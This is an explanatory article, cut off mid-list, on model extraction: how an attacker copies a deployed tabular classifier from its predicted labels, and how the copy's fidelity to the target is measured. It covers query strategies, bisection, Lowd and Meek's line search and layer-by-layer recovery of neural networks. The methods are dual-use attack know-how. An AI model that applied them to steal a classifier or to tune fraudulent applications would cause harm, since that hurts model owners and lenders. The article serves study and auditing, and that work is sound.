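# Copying a tabular classifier from its predicted labels: how the surrogate is trained and how its fidelity is measured

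## What does it mean to copy a classifier from its labels?

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. A tabular classifier takes a row of a table, such as a loan application, a patient record or a card transaction. Each column of the table, also called a feature, holds one kind of fact. Numeric columns such as income take any value within a range, while categorical columns such as housing status take one value from a short list (owner, tenant, other). Companies usually train these classifiers, which means they run an algorithm that fits the program to past rows with known outcomes. They then let customers, branch offices or the public use the classifier through a website or a programming interface.

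Anyone who can send rows to that interface and read the answers can train a second classifier on those answers to behave like the first. Security researchers call this model extraction or model stealing. The deployed classifier is the target, M, and the copy is the surrogate, S.

Suppose a lender's classifier approves applicants whose income is at least 30 (thousand) and whose debt ratio, the share of income that goes on repaying debt, is at most 0.4. It refuses everyone else. On a chart with income along the bottom and debt ratio up the side, the approved applicants fill a block at the lower right. Its vertical edge at income 30 and horizontal edge at ratio 0.4 form the decision boundary, where the predicted label changes. The vertical edge stops at 0.4. Above that ratio, the classifier refuses applicants with incomes of 20 and 80 alike, so the income rule has no effect on the labels there.

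Copying M from its labels means locating that boundary. This looks easy with two columns, where the boundary can be drawn on a chart. *LoMime* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026), a paper on attacking tabular classifiers through their labels alone, uses a target with 446 columns and 30 classes, which is far too many columns to plot.

### What the attacker sees

Each row that the attacker sends to M is a query. The query budget is the number of rows the attacker can send, given the price, any cap on requests and the risk that the owner notices. In the label-only setting, also called the hard-label setting, each query returns only the predicted class, such as "refused", and not how close the decision was. Many services also return a soft label, which lists the probability of every class, so an attacker who sees a refusal at 51% knows that the row is near the boundary.

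The problem is older than commercial prediction services. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, studied a spammer who can test messages against a filter and learns only whether each one gets through. Their attacker starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it passes, and changes the first into the second one feature at a time until the label flips. From there the attacker can work out how much weight a linear filter (one that adds up weighted features and compares the sum with a threshold) gives to every feature. The spammer modelled the filter only to find a message that would pass and was close to the one they wanted to send. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, set out to copy the model itself. They attacked models that they had set up in their own accounts at Amazon and BigML, which returned confidence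 scores along with labels, and rebuilt a decision tree for German credit records exactly with 1,150 queries. They also tested withholding the scores as a defence. For several types of model, their surrogates still matched the target on more than 99% of inputs, but needed up to 100 times as many queries. They did not try label-only copying on decision trees, the type of model closest to the lender's rule.

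### One pass through the attack

The attack is a loop of four steps, and the lender's classifier is small enough to follow it by hand.

1. Get or make some rows. The attacker has two real applications, both with a debt ratio of 0.2, one with an income of 22 and the other with 46.
2. Send them to M. It refuses the first and approves the second.
3. Train S on the answers. A decision tree with a single split puts its threshold halfway between the two incomes, so S approves anyone with an income of 34 or more.
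4. Repeat with new rows. The attacker sends an income of 34, where S is least certain, and M approves. The retrained S moves its threshold to 28. The attacker sends 28, M refuses, and S settles on 31.

After four queries, S agrees with M on every row the attacker has sent, but it approves an applicant with an income of 50 and a debt ratio of 0.7, whom M refuses. All four rows had the same debt ratio, so their labels could not have revealed the second condition. Much of the published work on these attacks concerns how to choose rows that reveal such conditions within the query budget.

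Four sets of rows appear in nearly every account of the attack.

| Dataset | Rows in it | Who holds it | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| D_M | past rows with their true outcomes | the owner of M | training M |
| D_A, the auxiliary data | real rows the attacker has before the first query | the attacker | a starting point for queries |
| D_S, the synthetic set | rows the attacker has sent to M, with the labels M returned | the attacker | training S |
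| D_N, the neutral dataset | rows with no part in training M, querying it or training S | whoever tests the copy | comparing S with M |

D_S is called synthetic because most of its rows are invented or altered from real ones, though it also includes the two real applications above once the attacker has obtained their labels from M. D_N must be kept separate from the other sets because S was trained on M's labels for D_S, and the toy surrogate scores four out of four on D_S. D_A and D_M may overlap. *AUTOLYCUS* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2023), an earlier attack by the same three authors that also uses explanations of each prediction, allows the attacker's starting rows to include some of the target's training rows. In a data-free attack, D_A is empty and the attacker invents every row.

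### What the attacker knows beforehand

The attacker in LoMime knows the type of model (such as a neural network or a decision tree), the number of features, the number of classes and the range of values of each feature. The attacker does not know the model's architecture or its parameters (the numbers set during training), and sees neither confidence scores nor training rows. In the lender example, the attacker would know that M is a decision tree with two numeric features and two classes, and that the debt ratio lies between 0 and 1, but would not know either threshold.

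Oksuz and colleagues call these strict black-box constraints. The US standards agency NIST (2025) reserves "black-box" for an attacker with query access and minimal knowledge, sometimes none, of the system. It uses "gray-box" for an attacker who knows the architecture but not the parameters, or who has data like the training data and knows the feature representation. By these definitions, LoMime's attacker is closer to gray-box than the paper's wording suggests. An auditor deciding whether a published attack applies to a given service is better off checking each of the attack's assumptions than relying on these labels.

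Most of these details are easy to find. An application form lists the columns and often rejects values outside their range, and M's answers reveal the classes. The model type is harder to find. In *AUTOLYCUS*, Oksuz and colleagues argue that an expert can infer it while training surrogates. Tramèr and colleagues describe training one candidate of each type on the same stored answers and keeping the one that agrees best with M on test rows. The attacker needs only one set of queries to M for all the candidates.

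Most attacks assume that the attacker can set every feature directly, and this assumption deserves more attention than it gets. Tramèr and colleagues distinguish such direct queries from indirect ones, where the service turns raw input into features by a procedure the attacker may not know. For example, if the lender's form asks for salary and monthly repayments and the server computes the ratio, the attacker can still reach any point on the chart but has to guess the formula first.

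The attacker's starting rows also vary between papers. Oksuz and colleagues describe LoMime's strategy as consistent with data-free assumptions, yet their experiments start with real rows equal to about a tenth of the target's training set (150 against 1,600 in one case, and 1,000 against 10,000 in the other two). In *CUTPURSE*, the most recent of these attacks on tabular classifiers, Magara, Zhang and colleagues (2026) start with only one or five rows per class. But their target returns class probabilities with every answer, so their figures do not carry over to a service that returns only labels. The problem is larger for image classifiers. Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025), in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, reviewed 47 papers on stealing image classifiers and found that only a small fraction stated what the attacker knows and can do. Some of those papers then ran experiments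 that did not match the attacker they had described.

### Three things a copy can aim at

*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) separates three goals that people casually group together as "stealing a model". Here, x is a row, y is its true label, and M(x) and S(x) are the labels that the original model and the surrogate give it.

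- Task accuracy: S(x) = y on as many rows as possible. The standard is the truth, and M is merely a source of labels.
- Fidelity: S(x) = M(x) on as many rows as possible, from some stated set or distribution of rows. The standard is M, mistakes included.
- Functional equivalence: S(x) = M(x) on every possible row, including rows that no applicant would ever submit.

Accuracy and fidelity differ when M makes mistakes. Suppose an applicant with an income of 28 and almost no debt would repay, but M refuses them. An accurate surrogate would approve this applicant, while a faithful one would refuse. If M is right about 90 applicants in 100, a surrogate that is right about all 100 has a fidelity of only 90%, and one with perfect fidelity is wrong about 10. In LoMime's experiments, the undefended target for one dataset predicts the true label on only about 60% of unseen rows, so a surrogate with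 perfect fidelity would be wrong on about 40% of them.

The accuracies of S and M on the same rows cannot differ by more than the share of rows on which the models disagree, so a fidelity of 98% puts S within two percentage points of M's accuracy. But similar accuracies don't imply high fidelity. If there are two classes and both models are right on 90% of rows, their fidelity can be anywhere from 80%, when their mistakes fall on different rows, to 100%, when they make the same mistakes. A surrogate's accuracy is therefore poor evidence that it copies the target. Tramèr and colleagues noted in 2016 that a copy can even predict the true labels better than the target while matching the target badly.

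Two models are functionally equivalent if they give the same output for every possible input, even if their parameters differ. If incomes come in whole thousands, for example, a surrogate with its threshold at 29.5 is functionally equivalent to one with its threshold at 30. For larger models, even checking equivalence is hard. Jagielski and colleagues prove that deciding whether two neural networks agree on every input is NP-hard in general, which means that no known method solves every case in reasonable time, even given both sets of weights. NIST reports this result as showing that *extracting* an equivalent model is NP-hard, which goes further than the theorem supports.

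Papers on tabular attacks often describe a surrogate as functionally equivalent when they measure only fidelity, which is a weaker goal. Magara and colleagues say that their attacker trains a functionally equivalent surrogate, but they measure success by agreement on held-out rows. LoMime also calls its surrogate functionally equivalent and reports fidelity.

### Why anyone would want a copy

The first motive is to avoid paying for predictions. A company that pays for each prediction from M can buy enough of them to train S, then make its own predictions for free. In 2016, Google's minimum price for access to a model that its owner rented out was 50 cents per 1,000 queries, so 10,000 queries could cost as little as five dollars. This buyer needs only accuracy, so it benefits if S corrects some of M's errors.

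Other attackers want S so they can test inputs before sending them to M. A fraudster can try altered applications on S without the lender seeing them, then submit only the version that S approves. This works only if S and M agree close to the boundary, where the altered applications lie, and agreement on typical applicants doesn't guarantee that. Another attacker wants to know whether a certain person's record was in D_M. This is called membership inference, and it can reveal, for example, that someone took part in a clinical trial for a particular disease. According to Oksuz and colleagues, one established label-only method needs roughly 10,000 queries per person, so checking 100 people takes a million. An attacker with a copy queries M only during the extraction and can then test any number of people offline. Oksuz and colleagues concede that querying M directly may still take fewer queries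 for a handful of people.

Copying also has lawful uses, and the model's owner may need it. Unceta, Nin and Pujol (2020), in *Copying Machine Learning Classifiers*, consider an organisation that can still run its classifier but can get only hard labels from it, and has lost the training data or cannot retrain for some other reason. Their cases include a system that scores mortgage risk for people who are not yet the bank's clients, and a loan-default model that the bank wanted in a form it could keep updating. An owner can query the model almost freely, so the query limit that constrains every attack hardly matters. Unceta and colleagues also point out that copying differs from ordinary learning, where two identical rows may have different true outcomes. M always gives the same row the same label, so a flexible enough surrogate can fit every label without error, and there is no limit to the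 number of new rows M can label.

An auditor who can only query a closed system can use this technique to get a readable account of it, by fitting a small decision tree as S and reading its splits. The account is accurate only to the extent that S agrees with M. After the four queries above, for example, the auditor would have reported that the lender requires an income of 31 and ignores debt.

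## How is fidelity measured, and what makes a dataset neutral?

An auditor can find a copy's fidelity with a simple count: get a label for each row from both models, then divide the number of matching labels by the number of rows:

F = (1/|D_N|) · Σ 1[S(x) = M(x)]

Here |D_N| is the number of rows in the neutral dataset, the sum runs over every row x in it, and 1[...] is 1 when the two labels match and 0 when they differ. If the models agree on 913 rows out of 1,000, F is 0.913. F doesn't use the true labels, so a lender can compute it on new applications without waiting years to learn who repays.

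### How precise is the number?

Magara and colleagues define fidelity as the expected agreement over the whole population of inputs. They estimate it from held-out rows because nobody can observe the full population. The estimate, F, would differ slightly on another sample of rows. Its standard error is √(F(1 − F)/n), where n is the number of rows. For 913 agreements in 1,000 rows, the standard error is 0.0089, and 1.96 standard errors on either side give a 95% interval of about ±0.017, from 0.896 to 0.930.

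The confidence interval around a fidelity score narrows only with the square root of the number of evaluation rows. At a fidelity near 0.9, an interval of ±0.01 requires about 3,500 evaluation rows, and many tables are too small to provide them. The smallest table in *CUTPURSE* has 569 rows, of which 85 are used for evaluation. A single disagreement there moves the score by 1.18 percentage points, and the interval around a score of 0.9 is about ±0.064. Magara and colleagues do not interpret small differences on that table.

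The formula fails when there are no disagreements, because it gives an interval of zero width. In that case, the 95% upper limit on the true disagreement rate is about 3/n, where n is the number of rows tested. Tramèr and colleagues hold back 30% of each table for testing, which is 45 rows for Iris, a table of 150 flowers. A copy that matches M on all 45 could still disagree with it on about 6% of flowers. With 10,000 matching rows, the limit falls to 0.03%.

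These intervals cover only the variation in the score from randomly sampling the rows of D_N. They leave out the variation from retraining M or S.

### What makes a dataset neutral?

Oksuz and colleagues use the term "neutral dataset" in LoMime for what others call a test set, an evaluation set or held-out data. This dataset should meet three conditions.

- **It shares no rows with D_M, D_A or D_S.** S has already seen M's labels for D_S, which normally includes D_A. D_M causes a different problem. The targets in LoMime are right on nearly all of their own training rows but on only 51% to 66% of others. On D_M, then, M's label is almost always the true one, and F turns into a measure of S's accuracy. It could come out higher or lower than on fresh rows.
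- **Its source is stated.** Fidelity belongs to a population. A copy that agrees with M on 95% of a city branch's applicants may do worse on farmers, whose incomes and debts combine differently.
- **Nobody has used it to choose S.** This covers the choice of model type, of settings and of when to stop querying, as well as the choice between finished copies.

LoMime does not show whether any of the three conditions is met. The 0.913 above is its score on the Location dataset after 100,000 queries, but Oksuz and colleagues do not give the size or source of D_N, or say how they kept it separate from the other sets. Location has 5,010 rows, of which 1,600 trained the target and 150 went to the attacker, so at most 3,260 were left. The interval would be about ±0.010 if D_N held all of them and ±0.055 if it held 100. Their tables also give two figures for the target's accuracy on unseen Location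 rows, 0.598 and 0.608, which suggests a different run or a different set of rows. The scores come from single runs, which Oksuz and colleagues describe as representative. They say the variation between repeated runs was negligible but publish no figures for it.

The attack's stopping rule bears on the third condition. The attack can stop either when the budget runs out or when S reaches a "desired level of fidelity", and the paper does not specify which rows the attacker would use to check this. If those rows are D_N, the final score is biased upwards, because the attack stops when S happens to score well on them. Checking fidelity also requires M's labels for the rows, and each label uses one query.

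The same paper gives a useful comparison for 0.913. To test defences, Oksuz and colleagues trained more networks on the same Location rows as the target, but changed the training to discourage memorising. The closest of these agreed with the target on 87% of rows, so the copy made from labels matched it better than any of them. However, these networks differed from the target by design, and the paper does not include a plain retraining of the target to compare with.

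### One surrogate, several scores

The choice of rows can change F far more than sampling error does. After four queries to the lender's classifier M, the surrogate S approves anyone with an income of at least 31, while M requires an income of at least 30 and a debt ratio of at most 0.4. Suppose the form accepts incomes from 0 to 100. Of 1,000 past applicants, suppose 60 earned at least 31 and had a ratio above 0.4, and five earned at least 30 but less than 31 and had a ratio of at most 0.4. S and M disagree on those 65 people.

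| Rows used for the comparison | F |
|---|---|
| The attacker's four queries | 100% |
| The 1,000 past applicants | 93.5% |
| Rows drawn uniformly from all possible incomes and ratios | 58.2% |
| The same uniform draw, with M's approvals and refusals weighted equally | 70.5% |
| Pairs of rows just above and below the 0.4 debt limit, with incomes over 31 | 50% |

All five figures are correct, and which one to use depends on what the copy is for. A company that wants free predictions for ordinary customers needs the second row of the table, while a fraudster who plans to adjust an application until it passes needs the last.

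New queries generated by the attacker's own method can't replace D_N either, even if S has never seen them. Good query methods concentrate queries near the decision boundary, where labels are hardest to match, so testing on these queries tends to underestimate S's fidelity on real customers. Magara and colleagues found a related problem when estimating the typical spread of each feature. Their attack did worse when it estimated the spread from its accumulated queries than from a handful of real rows, which they attribute to the concentration of queries near the boundary.

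Tramèr and colleagues report agreement on held-out rows of the real table and on 10,000 rows drawn uniformly from the input space. Either agreement rate can be higher. When the attack used confidence scores, its copy of a decision tree built on a survey about steak agreed with the target on 92.45% of held-out rows and 86.40% of uniform ones. For a tree that detects spam, the copy agreed on 87.20% of held-out emails and 100.00% of uniform rows. That tree has 46 features, and real emails probably occupy a small part of the space. If they kept to the lower half of every feature's range, a uniform row would fall in that region about once in 70 trillion draws.

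When the target returned only labels, copies of multi-class logistic regressions (linear models that choose among several classes) agreed with it more often on held-out rows than on uniform ones under every query strategy. Tramèr and colleagues suggest that real rows lie far from these models' boundaries on average, so a copy can put a boundary slightly in the wrong place without mislabelling many of them. For neural networks, average agreement was 99.16% on held-out rows and 98.24% on uniform ones. The paper prints these figures under its symbols for error, but they make sense only as rates of agreement.

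An owner who has lost the training data may have no real rows to test on. Unceta and colleagues therefore measure an *empirical fidelity error*, the share of synthetic rows on which the copy and the original disagree, which is 1 − F on those rows. They warn that a low error doesn't guarantee a good copy unless the rows cover the whole input space. Where they also had the original data, the error on it was generally very different. In experiments on 60 public datasets, with a million uniform rows for each, they multiplied the original's accuracy by F to predict the copy's accuracy. The copies mostly did better than predicted, which Unceta and colleagues attribute partly to disagreements in regions that contain no real data. Their formula also tends to underestimate the copy's accuracy because it counts every disagreement as a mistake by the copy, even though with two classes a copy that disagrees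 with a wrong original is right.

Uniform rows can also miss a class almost entirely. If M approves one possible row in 10,000, a million uniform rows contain about 100 approvals, and S could get all of them wrong and still score 99.99%. In *Sampling Unknown Decision Functions to Build Classifier Copies*, Unceta, Palacios and colleagues (2019) use a balanced error, which takes the same number of rows from each class that M predicts. (Their printed formula counts matches, but they treat values near zero as good, so it should count mismatches.) Each of their reference sets holds ten million uniform points. They check each set by training a copy on it and measuring how well the copy agrees with the original model on the real data. They were satisfied with the results for five of their six datasets. On the sixth, a table of Indian liver patients, the balanced error was about 8% on the reference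 points and more than a third on the real data, and they say they are not confident in their evaluation there.

Researchers who work on images often measure agreement close to the boundary by *transferability*. They alter an input slightly until S changes its label, then check whether M's label changes too. Oliynyk and colleagues compared 12 papers that report transferability and found that the largest alteration allowed ranged from 0.01 to 0.9. Larger alterations transfer more easily, so the scores are not comparable across papers. Transferability is harder to define for tables because their columns have different units, so someone has to decide, for example, how large a change in income is equivalent to a given change in debt ratio.

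### Comparing probabilities instead of labels

F counts every match equally, whether M gave the label a probability of 51% or 99%. Where both models give probabilities, Tramèr and colleagues also compute the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the gaps between the two models' probabilities for each class. It is 0 when the probabilities are identical and 1 when no class gets a nonzero probability from both models. If M gives refusal a probability of 51% and S gives it 90%, the labels match but the distance is 0.39. If S gives it 49% instead, the labels differ but the distance is only 0.02. For two-class logistic regressions copied from confidence scores, the average distance was below one in a billion on both held-out and uniform rows. An attacker who sees only labels cannot compute this distance, but an owner who obtains a suspected copy can.

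Comparing the share of each label is a much weaker test. M and S could each refuse 30 of 100 applicants but none of the same people. Their label shares would match, but fidelity would be 40%.

LoMime's attack aims for a distribution-level match. It chooses queries that raise the mutual information between the two models' answers (how much one model's answer reveals about the other's) while also accounting for label agreement. This balance is necessary because a surrogate that refused everyone M approves and approved everyone M refuses would have the highest possible mutual information with M but a fidelity of zero. Oksuz and colleagues describe the finished surrogate as approximating M's predictive distribution, but the extraction scores they publish are label agreement and test accuracy.

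### Reporting the best copy

Training a model twice on the same rows can give different models, because many training algorithms make random choices. Researchers therefore often train several surrogates, called refits, on one set of answers. According to Magara and colleagues, AUTOLYCUS reported only the refit most similar to the target, as measured on the evaluation set itself.

Reporting only the best of several refits can inflate the fidelity figure. Suppose 20 refits all have a true fidelity of 0.90, and their scores on a small evaluation set vary around it with a standard deviation of 0.03. The best of the 20 scores is, on average, about 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the published figure would be around 0.956.

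Magara and colleagues report the mean instead, over 20 refits for decision trees and 10 for random forests (groups of trees that vote). This removes the bias, but the mean is the fidelity to expect from an attacker who keeps a refit at random. A careful attacker would hold back some of M's answers and keep the refit that matches them best. To score this attacker fairly, the held-back answers should count towards the query budget, and F should be computed on rows that weren't used to choose the refit.

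Measured fidelity also depends on chance differences between trained targets. According to Magara and colleagues, AUTOLYCUS varied the attacker's starting rows but attacked one trained target for each setting, so its reported spread excludes those differences. For their own main comparisons, they split each table ten times and trained a new target on each split. Their 95% intervals come from resampling the 30 combinations of dataset and model type, so the intervals reflect variation among those combinations and are a poor guide to results on a new table.

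In one check, Magara and colleagues let selection favor AUTOLYCUS over their own attack, CUTPURSE. On the 20 combinations with numeric columns, CUTPURSE beat AUTOLYCUS by an average of 5.5 points when both used one step-size rule and 4.0 points when both used another. The lead fell to 3.3 points when AUTOLYCUS could use whichever rule scored higher on each combination. However, they chose one setting of CUTPURSE in an exploratory sweep before fixing it for every target. If the sweep used the same tables, some bias toward CUTPURSE remains.

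### What to publish with the score

Oliynyk and colleagues reviewed image attacks and drew recommendations that they consider valid for other kinds of data. Four of the recommendations are about measuring fidelity.

- Report fidelity and accuracy together, and give the target's accuracy as well, since the surrogate's means little without it. No single measure appeared in all 47 papers they reviewed.
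- Count any validation rows that M has labelled as part of the query budget.
- Check the attacker's data for accidental overlap with the target's training and test data. Earlier papers either removed the shared rows or reported how many there were.
- Leave a dataset's official test set whole. Taking the attacker's rows from it changes what later papers would have to compare against.

The last of these needs adapting for tables. Magara and colleagues, for example, split each of their six tables themselves, with 75% of the rows for the target, 15% for evaluation and 10% for the attacker. The nearest equivalent to an official test set is a published list of the rows in each part. Anyone who scores on uniform rows should also publish the range of each column, because the range changes the score. If the lender's form accepted incomes up to 200, the surrogate's F on uniform rows would fall from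 58.2% to 49.1%.

The recommendations don't include confidence intervals or repeated runs, but fidelity scores need both. The lender could report its surrogate's fidelity as "F = 0.935 ± 0.015 on 1,000 applications received in 2025, none of them used to train M, to query it or to choose S", followed by the range of scores across retrained targets.

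## How much does one label reveal, and how many are needed?

The number of queries needed for a good copy depends heavily on what the service returns. A yes/no label carries at most one bit, enough to rule out half of the remaining possibilities. With 30 classes, the limit is 4.9 bits. Most labels carry less because the attacker can often guess them. If the attacker is already 99% sure that an applicant will be refused, the label carries only 0.08 bits on average. Probabilities carry far more. According to Tramèr and colleagues, Amazon's service returned them with 16 significant digits in 2016, and one such number can hold about 53 bits.

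### Solving equations from probabilities

Logistic regression shows the difference clearly. The model multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and a constant β to get t, and converts t to a probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). Anyone who sees p can compute t = ln(p/(1 − p)), so each query gives one linear equation in the weights and β. A model with d features has d + 1 unknowns, so d + 1 queries are enough to find them, provided no equation follows from the others.

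Suppose a second lender uses a logistic regression with t = 0.1 × income − 5 × debt ratio − 2, and approves applicants when p is at least 0.5, which is when t is at least 0. An attacker who knows none of these numbers sends three rows.

| Income | Debt ratio | Probability returned | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 0.5000 | 20w₁ + β = 0 |
| 40 | 0 | 0.8808 | 40w₁ + β = 2 |
| 40 | 0.4 | 0.5000 | 40w₁ + 0.4w₂ + β = 0 |

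The first two equations give w₁ = 0.1 and β = −2, and the last one then gives w₂ = −5. Tramèr and colleagues copied two-class logistic regressions this way with 41 queries on average and 113 at most. The number of queries doesn't depend on the size of the owner's training set, and the attacker can send all the rows in one batch.

A label from a linear classifier gives only an inequality on the model's parameters. If the classifier refuses an applicant with an income of 20 and a debt ratio of 0.2, then 20w₁ + 0.2w₂ + β is below 0, which is true for infinitely many combinations of w₁, w₂ and β.

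### Finding a boundary by bisection

At a debt ratio of 0.2, the first lender's classifier M refuses an income of 20 and approves one of 60, so its cut-off lies between them. The attacker can send the midpoint, keep the half in which the label changes, and repeat. M approves 40 and 30, then refuses 25, 27.5, 28.75, 29.38, 29.69 and 29.84. After eight queries the cut-off lies between 29.84 and 30, a gap of 40/256, or about 0.16 thousand. If the form takes only whole thousands, six queries are always enough to find the cut-off exactly. No method can guarantee finding it in fewer, because there are 40 possible cut-offs and five yes/no answers can distinguish only 32.

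An attacker querying random incomes between 20 and 60 would need about 500 queries to match bisection's gap on average. Halving that gap would take another 500 random queries, but only one more with bisection.

Finding a linear boundary takes one bisection per feature. The second lender's cut-off is an income of 30 at a debt ratio of 0.2 and an income of 40 at a ratio of 0.4, and the boundary is the straight line through those two points. With d features, d crossing points fix the boundary unless they are degenerate, as when all three points for three features lie on one line. At eight labels per bisection, 64 features would take 512 labels. Small errors in the crossing points cause errors in the weights, so an accurate copy takes more labels per feature.

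This shortcut depends on knowing that the model is linear. On the first lender's decision tree, the same two bisections both find a cut-off of 30, which suggests that debt ratio doesn't matter.

Tramèr and colleagues, and later researchers, compare their attacks with Lowd and Meek's line search, which measures the weights one at a time. The search starts from two rows that differ in one feature and get different labels.

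1. Bisect that feature to reach a row just on one side of the boundary.
2. Move the same feature by a known amount, away from the boundary.
3. For every other feature, take larger and larger steps until the label flips back, then bisect to find the exact distance.
4. If even a very large step in both directions changes nothing, set that feature's weight to zero.

The distances give the ratios between the weights. Starting from the second lender's boundary at an income of 30 and a debt ratio of 0.2, the attacker lowers the income to 20. Either 10 more of income or 0.2 less of debt ratio restores approval, so the weight on debt ratio is −50 times the weight on income. Labels can't reveal the overall scale of the weights, because doubling every weight and β leaves every label unchanged, so a surrogate can match the labels without knowing the scale.

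Categorical columns are harder because no value lies halfway between owner and tenant. Many models turn such a column into several yes/no columns, one per value (one-hot encoding). Lowd and Meek prove that if a linear classifier has only yes/no features, even deciding whether a feature can ever change the label is NP-complete. A feature with a tiny weight can change the label only if the other weights can add up to almost exactly the threshold, and no known method finds such a combination quickly in every case. If there is also a numeric column, such as income, the attacker can avoid this problem by using bisection to find the income at which the label changes, once for an owner and once for a tenant. The difference between the two cut-offs measures the weight of housing status.

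### How close attacks come to the minimum

*Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2018) treats the attack as a case of active learning, in which the learner chooses which examples to have labelled. For a linear classifier with d features and a target error of ε, the number of labels needed grows roughly as d/ε with random rows and as d × log(1/ε) with well-chosen ones.

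The experiments measure error as the distance between the two models' weight vectors after scaling each to length one. The algorithm keeps track of every boundary consistent with the answers so far and constructs each new query to shrink that set quickly. On a table of handwritten digits with 64 features, it reached an error of 0.0001 with 900 queries, which would have cost nine cents at Amazon's price. The minimum is about 840 queries. An attacker can end up with at most 2^q different surrogates after q yes/no answers, and each surrogate is within 0.0001 of only a tiny share of the possible directions in 64 dimensions, so it takes about 840 answers to cover them all.

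Lowd and Meek's line search did worse in the same experiments. On a breast cancer table it had an error of 0.162 after 940 queries, while the newer algorithm got below 0.0001 with 400. Chandrasekaran and colleagues acknowledge that the line search was not designed to minimise this kind of error, and warn that the distance between weight vectors is often a poor guide to how many rows a model gets wrong.

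If the model is linear, even an attacker who can't choose which rows to query can infer the labels of some other rows. *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (Otto, Kurtz and colleagues, 2026) works out which labels follow from a set of answers. For instance, if M refuses one applicant and approves another, it must also refuse anyone on the line through them beyond the refused one. The attacker can check whether the answers already determine a new row's label by solving a small optimisation problem, without another query. Trees don't allow this inference, since a tree can refuse incomes of 20 and 60 and approve those between.

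### What random queries miss

Bisection works only after the attacker has found two rows with different labels. Suppose M has a rule that covers 0.1% of the input space and reverses the label there. The probability that 1,000 uniform queries all miss this region is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. Reducing that probability to 5% takes about 3,000 queries, and a single hit would reveal only that the region exists. The attacker would then need to bisect outwards along each feature to find its edges.

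Regions this small are common in decision trees. A leaf, the end point of a path through the tree, covers 1/1,024 of the space if ten splits lead to it and each halves what remains. If a tree had 1,024 such leaves, 1,000 queries drawn uniformly from the space would miss about 385 of them. The surrogate would have no evidence for the labels of those leaves, though it would get some right by luck.

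Choosing rows carefully doesn't always reduce the number of labels needed. Chandrasekaran and colleagues note that an active learner needs between about log(1/ε) and about 1/ε labels, depending on the target, and at the upper end choosing rows is no better than drawing them at random. A target with a small isolated region falls at the upper end. Real rows help if some customers fall inside the region, which is one reason attackers start with real rows. *Beyond Labeling Oracles* (2023) argues that the low query counts in the extraction literature come mostly from the data the attacker already holds, and that they greatly overstate the attacks' power.

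### Retraining on labels alone

In 2016, Tramèr and colleagues compared three ways to use a limited number of labels. The baseline trains a surrogate on uniform random rows. *Line-search retraining* uses bisection to find rows close to the target's boundary and trains on those. *Adaptive retraining* starts with uniform rows, then repeatedly queries rows near the surrogate's own boundary and retrains. They set the number of labels in proportion to the number of parameters in the target, up to 100 labels per parameter.

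| Target | Average queries with probabilities | Average queries with labels only | Agreement from labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-class logistic regression | 41 | 827 | over 99% |
| Multi-class logistic regression | 260 | 26,000 | over 99.9% |
| Neural network with 20 hidden neurons | 5,410 | 108,200 | over 98% |
| Support vector machine with a curved boundary | gives no probabilities | 2,050 | over 99% |

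Adaptive retraining was the best of the three strategies for every target except the neural networks, where neither it nor line search did much better than uniform rows. Line search also did no better than uniform rows on multi-class regressions, possibly because the attacker had to split the searches among several boundaries. For two-class regressions, Lowd and Meek's attack overtook adaptive retraining once the budget was large enough to search along every feature. That took 2,050 queries on average, 50 times the number of probabilities that equation solving would have used.

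These figures are a decade old and come from small models. Tramèr and colleagues left out decision trees because they expected retraining to work badly on them. Tree-building algorithms are greedy: they fix one split at a time, so a slightly wrong choice near the top affects everything below it. Tramèr and colleagues' own attack on trees varied one feature at a time and identified each leaf by its label and confidence score together, so a change in identifier marked a split. The tree built on the steak survey they used has 193 leaves but only 28 distinct identifiers. With labels alone it would have five, and the attack would miss a split between two leaves with the same label.

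Chandrasekaran and colleagues copied decision trees from labels alone. For each random row, their method compares the tree that best fits the labels so far with the best tree that labels this row differently. If the two fit about equally well, it sends the row to M. Otherwise, it sends the row only some of the time. On the Adult table of census records, this took 244,188 queries, compared with 18,323 for the attack that used identifiers. Chandrasekaran and colleagues report test accuracy, which is weak evidence that the copies are faithful. On the steak survey, the target was right on 52.1% of test rows and the copy on 73.1%. If both figures come from the same rows, the copy disagreed with its target on at least 21% of them.

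According to work that Otto and colleagues cite, attackers can recover a tree exactly if the service also returns counterfactuals, the smallest input changes that would flip a decision.

### Recovering a neural network exactly

For neural networks, there is an alternative to retraining that comes from cryptography. Many networks use ReLU neurons, each of which computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. If the sum is positive, the neuron is active and outputs the sum. Otherwise it outputs zero. As long as no neuron switches between active and inactive, the network behaves like a linear model and its decision boundary is flat. The boundary bends where a neuron switches, so the positions of the bends contain information about the neurons' weights.

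*Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, Asiacrypt 2024) presented the first attack that copies a neural network exactly from labels alone. Researchers had previously described withholding the raw outputs as a defence against exact copying. The attack handles only two-class networks, and its computing time grows roughly as n × 2^(n² + n + k) for n neurons in k hidden layers. Four neurons in two layers take about 17 million steps, while ten neurons in two layers would take about 5 × 10^34.

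*Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, 2024) presents an attack that recovers the network one layer at a time, in polynomial rather than exponential time.

1. Bisect between two inputs with different labels to reach the decision boundary.
2. Follow the boundary in a straight line until it bends away.
3. Measure the slope of the boundary on both sides of the bend. The place where the two flat pieces meet lies on the surface where some neuron switches.
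4. Find another bend caused by the same neuron. Together the two usually fix the neuron's weights, up to an unknown multiplier, if the neuron is in the first layer. Deeper neurons need more bends.
5. Work out on which side of the surface the neuron is active. On the active side, later neurons tend to change faster, so the next bend usually comes sooner. The attacker measures both distances at many bends and takes a majority vote.

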